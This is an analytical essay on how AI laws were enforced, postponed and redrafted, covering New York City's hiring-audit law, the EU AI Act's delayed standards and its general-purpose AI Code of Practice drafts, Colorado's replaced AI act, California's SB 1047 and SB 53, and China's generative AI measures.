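In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases in the same material. Nobody has ruled on these, and some may be lawful. But the gap is too large to blame entirely on unclear rules, especially since the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

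The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them. Those who did suspect it had trouble reporting it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Null compliance was also a problem for the regulator, as it was for outside researchers. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process When Artificial Intelligence Is Used* (2025), the department struggled to spot breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits.

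The city agreed to most of the recommendations, including training staff, routing complaints properly and, where appropriate, interviewing employers and asking to see their tools in use. DLA Piper told employers to expect stricter enforcement, as did DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper sells legal advice and DCI carries out bias audits, so their predictions deserve the same caution as the GDPR surveys.

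### What a lead time can do by itself

A longer lead time makes compliance cheaper but doesn't raise the expected fine for breaking the rule. Suppose a bias audit costs $30,000 in a rush and $15,000 with a year's notice, and an employer without one faces a $100,000 fine if the city catches it. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is $5,000, so an employer that cares only about money skips the audit even with a year's notice. With a 20 percent chance, the expected fine is $20,000, so the employer complies if it has a year's notice but not if it has to rush. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the law covers its tool, the expected fine falls to $10,000 and it skips the audit in both cases.

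These numbers are invented, and many employers obey laws without calculating like this. But the example shows why New York would probably have gained little by giving employers another year under the same definition and enforcement. More time would have helped employers that already intended to comply, since auditors were scarce and many employers had no data. Truckers did reduce their violations even under light enforcement, but an inspector can easily see whether a truck has a logging device.

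The city could make breaches easier to detect by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a short statement of why it doesn't need one. The department could then check a random sample of the statements. A sample of 100 would show the share that are false to within about 10 percentage points, a much better estimate than anyone has now.

In Local Law 25 of 2026, the New York City Council ordered a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. Whoever conducts it will first have to find out which employers use the tools.

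## Case histories of AI laws postponed before they applied

New York's regulator postponed enforcement of the city's hiring law because it had not finished the detailed rules. The EU had a similar problem on a larger scale with its AI Act. The duties for high-risk AI systems were about to apply while the technical standards for meeting them were still drafts. Colorado also postponed its AI law, then replaced it before it applied.

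### The AI Act and its missing standards

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied after six months, and its duties for general-purpose AI models after a year. Its rules for high-risk AI systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Makers of regulated products with AI safety components had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

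The high-risk duties are hard to follow without standards because the Act mostly sets goals. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify how to measure it. Providers, the firms that develop the systems, can choose their own methods, but only following a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of compliance.

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August. They missed the new deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

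Both deadlines look unrealistic in hindsight. European standards take six years on average (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026), but the Commission had allowed less than two. It had also requested the standards fourteen months before the EU published the Act, so the drafters spent the first year working on standards for a law that legislators were still changing.

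CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others comment, the bodies would skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version of the standard. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, after the August 2026 application date.

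Skipping the final vote has the same weakness as an interim final rule. A mistake that an engineer points out during the enquiry may still appear in the published standard, and firms will then build to it. The standards bodies promised to start on the next version immediately, but this helps only if they finish it much faster than the first. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman also asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

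Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without those authorities, no company could get official approval to assess AI systems.

Laura Caroli, who worked on negotiating the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the delay in setting up enforcement authorities mattered more than the missing standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she points out that standards are voluntary, while the law can't work without authorities to enforce it. She is right about the law, but the two delays affect different people. A firm selling a hiring tool usually assesses the tool itself, so it can comply even if its government has no authority in place. Complying without a standard would be much harder, especially for a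 small firm with no lawyers to defend its own method.

### From a conditional date to a fixed one

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other compliance support. Once the Commission decided that this support was adequate, the duties would apply six months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for regulated products. Even without a decision, they would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposal as mainly about timing and implementation.

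Because of the backstops, the Commission's decision could only bring the duties forward. The hiring and credit duties would have applied before December 2027 only if the Commission had declared the support adequate before 2 June 2027. Firms would have had to plan for any date up to the backstop, with perhaps only six months' notice.

Parliament and Council dropped the condition and turned the backstops into fixed dates in the compromise negotiators reached in May 2026 (A&O Shearman, 2026). This gave firms a date they could plan around. The public lost the chance of an earlier start, though that chance was probably small because the standards were coming so slowly. The Commission could also no longer influence the date by deciding what counted as adequate.

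But with a fixed date, if the standards are late a third time, either the duties will apply without them or legislators will have to postpone again. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the Commission should have the support measures ready "in due time", but the regulation sets no consequence if it doesn't.

According to the regulation's footnotes, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the text on 29 June, but European Parliament Research gives 29 May for both. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied.

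For eight months after the Commission's proposal, firms faced a legal deadline that would probably move but might not. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised clients to keep preparing because the proposal might fail. Caroli argued that a separate bill changing only the dates could have passed in as little as a couple of months. The Commission instead put the dates in a package with many other amendments. This may have helped the other amendments, since the duties would have applied on time if the package failed, but it also prolonged the uncertainty for firms.

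### What the EU postponed, kept and changed

| Duties | Original application date | Date after the 2026 regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Same, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Most transparency duties, such as disclosing that a customer is talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
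| High-risk AI systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Postponing the high-risk duties also has a permanent effect. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The amending regulation clarifies that once a provider has sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties. The exemption used to cover hiring tools first sold before August 2026, and it now also covers those first sold in the following sixteen months.

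Providers therefore have a reason to release products before December 2027 and to avoid large improvements afterwards. Small companies similarly stayed below the $75 million threshold to avoid Section 404. The effect may be modest for AI because firms update their software often, but its size depends on what the authorities treat as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

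The regulation also changed the substance of the Act. Legislators narrowed the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, saying that the old definition was unclear and risked covering too much. The new definition excludes, for example, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Firms no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help them learn. Smaller companies can use a simplified quality management system.

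Legislators made the Act stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general systems that can foreseeably produce such material if their providers haven't taken reasonable precautions.

Some of these changes seem to correct errors, and the narrower definition came before any manufacturer had to comply with the old one. But the changes rest mostly on what firms and others expected to go wrong. When the US audit board rewrote its standard for Section 404, it could draw on two rounds of audits. EU legislators had no comparable evidence about which high-risk duties worked, because nobody had yet applied them.

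A commentary from Jean Monnet Saar, a European law project at Saarland University, criticises the Commission for collecting complaints in workshops and answering them one by one. It argues that the resulting technical changes are hard to interpret even for scholars who have studied the field for years. If so, changes meant to reduce uncertainty have also added to it.

### Which standards exist now

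By early December 2026 the EU had one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July and that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and checks its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) greatly overstates the standard's effect by saying that "this standard changes everything", because a firm that follows it still has no harmonised standard for the system itself, for instance on accuracy, logging or cybersecurity.

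The other standards are still drafts. The cybersecurity draft entered its public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for 12 January 2027. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, entered its enquiry fifteen months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for 30 May 2027.

The European Commission checks that a standard matches the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. For EN 18286, the citation came about three months after adoption. If the logging standard appears on schedule and its citation takes as long, the citation will come around the end of August 2027, three months before the duties apply. New York employers had about as much time with the final rules on bias audits. If the logging standard is delayed by another three months, firms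 will have no time between its citation and the start of the duties.

The sixteen-month postponement may give firms only three months with the finished logging standard. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because firms can start from the drafts, which may change little if the standards bodies skip the final vote.

In October 2026 the Commission also proposed to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission wants clearer deadlines and clearer rules on "common specifications", a fallback for when full standards aren't ready. Four years would still be twice the time the Act originally allowed between its entry into force and the start of the main high-risk duties.

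### Arguments about the extra time

Industry argued for postponement mostly on practical grounds. If the duties applied before the standards, firms would have to guess what would satisfy the authorities, and some would have to pay again when the standards arrived. The European Union accepted this argument in the regulation, citing the risk of a significant increase in costs. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, were pleased with the delay. But Clancy (2026) pointed out in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks still had to tell customers about chatbots from August.

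Critics worried more about the people affected by these decisions. One told Euronews that the EU should make compliance easier instead of cutting consumer rights. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, argued that the people most affected by AI are the least able to challenge it when only well-funded organisations can navigate the rules. In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

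Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about who should bear the burden of the missing standards. The postponement spares firms from paying for compliance measures without knowing whether they are sufficient, but it leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another sixteen months. Laws on discrimination and personal data still apply.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, made a different objection in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argued that most of the Act's problems come from its design, so firms will be just as uncertain when the new dates arrive. For example, the standards are meant to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless in another. There are also too few organisations qualified to assess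 products under several EU laws at once.

In the earlier example of acting now or waiting, a year without a useful rule allowed 5 units of harm, so sixteen months would allow about 6.7. If the rule is just as likely to be wrong after the delay, the public has suffered that harm without any benefit. The example leaves out what firms save by waiting for a standard, and those savings are the best argument for the delay.

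Raposo is right that new dates can't make one standard fit every field, but she goes too far in calling the changes more cosmetic than real. The changes to the definition of a safety component and the treatment of machinery matter a great deal to the manufacturers concerned. Legislators also told the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with the laws on particular products. Drafters can finish the incomplete standards if they use the extra time.

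One of her examples is weak. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. She objects that only a few leading developers can tell whether they have crossed this threshold, but those are the developers likely to be near it. The postponement also didn't affect this rule.

The shortage of assessors is a better example, and legislators tried to address it. From 27 July 2026 until January 2028, organisations that already assess products under other EU laws may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. This permission ends about six months before the duties for those products apply. A manufacturer that waits until spring 2028 may find fewer assessors available than one that starts in 2027.

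### The Medical Device Regulation

The EU had also postponed an earlier law, the Medical Device Regulation, which it adopted in April 2017 with a three-year lead time. In April 2020, a month before the regulation was due to apply, the EU delayed it by a year because of the pandemic.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applied from May 2021, but devices with certificates under the old law could stay on the market for up to three more years. This period was too short because too few organisations were approved to issue certificates under the new law. Officials feared hospitals would run short of devices, so in March 2023 the EU extended the period to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

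The 2023 extension had conditions that the AI Act's postponement lacks. To use the extra time, manufacturers generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with an assessor by September 2024, which gave them a reason to keep preparing. The AI Act's postponement benefits firms equally, whether or not they have prepared.

The EU could have done something similar with AI, for instance by giving extra time only to providers that had set up a quality management system. That would have been awkward in July 2026, when the standard for such systems was only just ready, but legislators could do so if they have to postpone again. The medical-device case also suggests that a new date helps little if the main problem is a shortage of assessors.

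### Colorado replaces its law before it applies

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It would have required developers of high-risk AI systems and the firms using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the law also required yearly impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's risks. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with public reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect.

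Colorado's AI Act was originally due to take effect in February 2026, about twenty months after it was signed. Legislators later moved the date to 30 June 2026 amid criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that consumer advocates and companies negotiated for several years, and that many technology firms warned the law would drive companies out of the state. Legislators debated the law over three sessions before passing a replacement, according to Mondaq.

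Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, then challenged the law in court on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law on 27 April 2026. The legislature had passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, by 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Firms must instead tell people about the tools, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer data correction and human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

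Some parts of the law became stricter. The new version covers many federally regulated firms that the old one exempted under certain conditions. It also voids contract clauses that make someone else cover the cost of a firm's own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a vendor and its customer can no longer agree in advance that only one of them will pay.

Much will depend on what counts as "materially influence", just as much depended on how New York defined a covered tool. Colorado's approach may still be easier to enforce, because people who receive an explanation after a rejection will know that software contributed to the decision. But they will receive one only if firms comply. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

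The January date isn't certain either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that xAI's pending lawsuit could still delay it.

### Two different kinds of delay

| | EU high-risk duties | Colorado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main cause | Late standards and national authorities | Objections to the law itself, then a lawsuit backed by the federal government |
| Total delay | 16 months for listed uses, 12 for regulated products | 11 months from the original date |
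| Change in duties | Most duties kept, narrower scope for some products | Prevention and assessment replaced by disclosure, explanation and review |
| Value of early preparation | Mostly kept | Partly lost |

There seems to be no survey of what early preparation cost firms under either law, but the earlier example gives a rough idea. Suppose one firm in Europe and one in Colorado each spent 1 million preparing for the original date. In Europe, a rival that waited saves about 67,000, which is sixteen months' interest at 5 percent. In Colorado, the rival saves about 600,000 if 60 percent of the money, an invented share, went on impact assessments and risk programmes.

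European averages may not show large differences between companies. A machinery maker that built its compliance around the AI Act, for example, may have to redo some of it once the Commission writes the new machinery requirements. Early compliance work can be useful even if the law no longer requires it. A Colorado employer whose impact assessment uncovered a biased hiring tool benefits from knowing, because other discrimination laws still apply.

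Some firms in Colorado lost out even though they had made no mistake. A federally regulated lender that had correctly concluded it was exempt from the old law may now have to prepare for the new one in seven and a half months, compared with the twenty months the old law had allowed.

It's harder to tell whether Colorado used the delay to correct errors. After years of debate, legislators changed their minds about the duty to prevent discrimination. But companies had opposed that duty from the start, and the law never applied, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination or how much it would have cost. The change could be a correction, a concession to the companies, or both. In Europe, at least some of the delay was due to missing standards, and anyone can check whether the standards bodies finish them.

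### What two cases cannot prove

Legislators mostly kept the AI Act's dates for duties that firms could meet without a harmonised standard, such as the bans and the chatbot disclosures, and postponed the duties that depended on standards. This pattern supports the official explanation for the delay, but less strongly than it seems to, because the high-risk duties were also the most expensive and the most contested. Legislators might have postponed them even if the standards had been ready.

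This section covers only laws that were postponed, so its two cases can't be used to estimate how often AI laws are postponed. The General Data Protection Regulation was also long, expensive and unpopular with many companies, but it applied on the date legislators had set two years earlier. A fair estimate would have to include AI laws that applied on time and attracted little attention.

The political causes are also hard to separate from the technical ones. Both laws came under pressure in 2025 and 2026, when the EU was trying to reduce the burden of regulation and the US government opposed state AI laws. The first version of Colorado's law might have survived in a different year. The EU might have kept its original dates if it had asked for the standards earlier, but it would still have faced opposition to the high-risk duties.

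It's also too early to say whether either delay improved compliance or reduced harm, because the rescheduled duties haven't applied yet. Researchers could already track European providers' spending and expectations and compare them with the progress of the standards. If spending rises when a standard appears, missing standards were probably holding firms back. If it stays low until autumn 2027 whatever the standards bodies publish, many firms are probably waiting to see whether the date moves again.

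## Draft-by-draft records of consultation on AI model rules

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the standards were late. It kept the original date for general-purpose AI models, although their guidance was also late, reaching providers only three weeks before the duties applied. That guidance, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act. Three drafts were published before the final text, so outsiders can follow a provision from one round of comments to the next.

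Most studies of US rules compare one proposal with one final rule. With a series of drafts, a researcher can also see which changes followed which round of comments, and which ones the drafters later reversed. The researcher picks a provision, compares its wording across drafts, and judges whether the requirements on firms became stricter or looser. The researcher then looks for comments that requested the change and for the drafters' explanation. Ideally, the researcher picks the provisions before reading the later drafts, because anyone looking for weakened provisions will find some. The three provisions followed here were among the most disputed, so they may have changed more than the rest of the Code.

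### Three drafts in four months

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia joined them, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

| Version | Published | Time to comment | Main items |
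| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 22 measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | 21 commitments |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | 18 commitments |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 commitments |

The three comment periods add up to 60 days, less than a single standard 12-week EU consultation. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Submissions fell only moderately, but the totals don't show whether small organisations dropped out. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the inclusive process but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier.

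The drafters were also short of time, with three weeks to read 354 submissions (about 17 a day) and publish a new draft. They warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they might not have got to the parts they had left unchanged. Unchanged wording is therefore poor evidence that they had rejected a comment.

The falling number of main items is also misleading, because the drafters merged many of them. But they did drop one layer of the Code, the performance indicators. One indicator was the percentage of a provider's risk levels that had matching safeguards, with a target of 100 percent. Some participants had read the indicators as compulsory, which the drafters said they had not intended.

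The third draft came about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final Code was due on 2 May 2025 and came ten weeks late. Companies pressed for a delay in enforcement, but the Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Providers had only 23 days with the final text before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

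### The list of systemic risks

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms linked to what those models can do. The Act defines the term only broadly, so the Code's list largely determines what providers have to test for.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
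| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control over AI | Listed | Listed as loss of human oversight | Listed | Listed |
| AI that automates AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation | Only if large-scale and harmful | Only if it causes large-scale harm | Listed in similar terms |
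| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | Moved to a list for "potential consideration" | Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |

The biggest change concerned discrimination. The drafters explained in the third draft that they had kept only those risks that are specific to the most capable models, and that other laws and other parts of the AI Act dealt better with the rest. WITNESS's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the changes to risk assessment, transparency and copyright undermined fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft.

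The drafters' reason was sensible at the time, since a hiring tool can discriminate whether or not it uses an advanced model. But the EU later postponed the duties for hiring and credit systems, among others, so part of the protection the drafters were relying on will take effect sixteen months late. They could not have known this in March 2025, but it shows how a reasonable change to one rule can leave a gap in protection when legislators delay another.

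The final Code partly reversed the change. Providers must consider a broader set of possible harms, including harms to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for their model. This gives them more discretion than they had under the first two drafts, when they had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk.

Narrowing the definition of manipulation may have improved the Code. The first draft's definition included the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which would be very hard to test before release. Testers can run an experiment on whether a model talks people into harmful decisions. But slow effects on what people know may matter just as much, and providers now have less reason to study them.

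### External evaluation before release

The drafters changed their position twice on whether outsiders must test a model before its release. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required providers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing". The drafters had not decided who counted as an expert or when a provider could skip the testing, and asked participants for advice on both.

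According to the drafters' notes, some participants wanted stricter requirements and others wanted testing to be voluntary. Providers feared that compulsory testing would become a system of official pre-approval, and pointed out that there were few qualified testers. The second draft required outside testers only for risks where a provider could not show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to test the model itself.

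The third draft was stricter. From November 2025, outside assessors would have examined every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless the model was derived from one already found safe or was "similarly safe" to another model. To count as similarly safe, a model could not score higher than the other one on tests of dangerous capabilities or have extra abilities, among other conditions. A developer's new flagship model would rarely qualify as similarly safe, because it is usually more capable than the last one.

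The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change because it made it harder for providers to excuse themselves from outside assessment. The think tank interface (2025) also argued for compulsory outside assessment and called the question "fiercely contested". Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that industry groups still found the assessments burdensome. The final Code kept the requirement but exempted "similarly safe" models and providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

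A researcher's conclusion about who won would depend on which drafts they compared, because the second draft appears to favor industry more than the first did, and the third appears to favor industry's critics more than the second did.

### Copyright and data from other firms

EU law lets companies copy material they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Website owners often opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. All versions of the Code required providers' own crawlers to obey it. The bigger changes concerned data that a provider gets from someone else:

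- In the first draft, providers had to make reasonable copyright checks before contracting for a dataset.
- In the second, they also had to seek assurances from the supplier and judge whether these were plausible. Without good assurances, they had to assess the dataset themselves, using random samples.
- In the third, they only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt (Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).
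- The final Code has no such measure. The third draft had six copyright measures, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts five in the final text.

The duty to ask how suppliers collected purchased data grew after the first round of comments, shrank after the second and disappeared after the third. The European Writers' Council had already called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Copyright law still applies to purchased data, but a provider can now follow the Code without asking where it came from.

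Authors and publishers did better on two other points. The third draft only required providers to make reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising works so thoroughly that it repeatedly produced infringing copies. The final Code requires technical safeguards against infringing output. Complaint procedures were optional in the first draft, compulsory for larger companies in the second, and compulsory for every signatory from the third on. But while the second draft let an author complain that a company had used a book without permission, later versions only covered complaints that the company had broken its commitments under the Code.

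### Complaints about privileged access

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of weakening the Code. They said that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had enjoyed privileged access, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The drafters ran special workshops for model providers in addition to the working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

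The groups also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

The organisers openly listed the provider workshops in the drafts as part of the process. They described the lead drafters as independent experts without financial interests in the outcome, and said they were seeking compromises between providers and civil society. There is a good case for such workshops because a handful of companies know most about how to test these models. US environmental officials similarly depended on factory operators' knowledge. But the organisers' statements don't establish whether other groups had an equal chance to respond to what the companies told them.

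The drafts confirm that providers had influence. The second draft required providers to check regularly whether they were following their own safety policies. The drafters removed this requirement from the third, explaining that providers in particular had complained about paperwork. But the same draft also made external evaluation stricter, against industry's wishes.

The last stage is the hardest to judge. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. No public draft appeared between 11 March and 10 July, the longest gap in the process, and the drafters removed the duty to check purchased datasets during that time. The second and third drafts had notes explaining many of the changes, but the final Code has none. There is also no complete public record of submissions like a US agency's docket,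 so outsiders can't tell who asked for the duty's removal or why the drafters agreed.

### Who signed, and enforcement since August 2026

The day after the Code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not yet decided whether to sign (Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*). Google and OpenAI later signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

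A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Signing doesn't create a presumption of compliance, though following a harmonised standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

The number of signatures is also weak evidence that the Code is good. Companies may sign because the final text requires little they weren't already doing. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticized the third draft for this, although it saw value in turning voluntary practices into a shared standard.

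Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine AI models, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and one for companies that build products on these models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

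The public has learned little from enforcement so far. No fine on a model provider seems to have been made public by early December. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed and that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it was already holding during the grace period. These dialogues could improve safety faster than a long legal case, but outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked for or what the companies changed.

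A lack of fines could therefore mean that providers comply, that the AI Office has persuaded them in private, or that it lacks the staff to find breaches. Understaffing is a serious possibility. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030.

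### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Earlier that month, legislators had softened the bill, partly in response to the AI company Anthropic. They dropped a planned regulator and limited the state's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm.

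Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. They published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took public comments for three weeks, and published the final version on 17 June. In it, they recommended more transparency, outside verification, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. They also noted that the evidence for some severe risks had grown since the draft.

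In July, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, along these lines. The July version still required outside audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

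SB 53 doesn't address the governor's main objection to the bill he vetoed, because it still singles out the largest developers regardless of how people use their models. It keeps the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators instead dropped the duties that AI companies had fought hardest, such as the general duty of care and the audits, so the veto message would have been a poor guide to the next bill.

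The expert report probably affected the outcome, since Wiener added the transparency duties within weeks of its publication. But the experts had also supported outside verification, which was later dropped. Their influence is difficult to separate from that of a governor who had already shown he would veto a stronger bill.

### China's generative AI measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It published the final version with six other government bodies on 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August, just over four months after the draft was published and about a month after the final version.

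| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Research and development as well as services | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | Providers must correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
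| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the measures | Penalties under existing laws |

The change to the training-data rule seems to have corrected a real flaw. Nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, so the earlier wording would have put every provider in breach from the first day. The government also called the final measures "interim", which suggested that it expected to revise them.

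But the final text doesn't show how strict the rules became in practice. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee published security requirements for these services. They include checking a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, of which at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Officials also review many services before release. The authorities later restored elsewhere much of the detail that the measures lost between April and July 2023.

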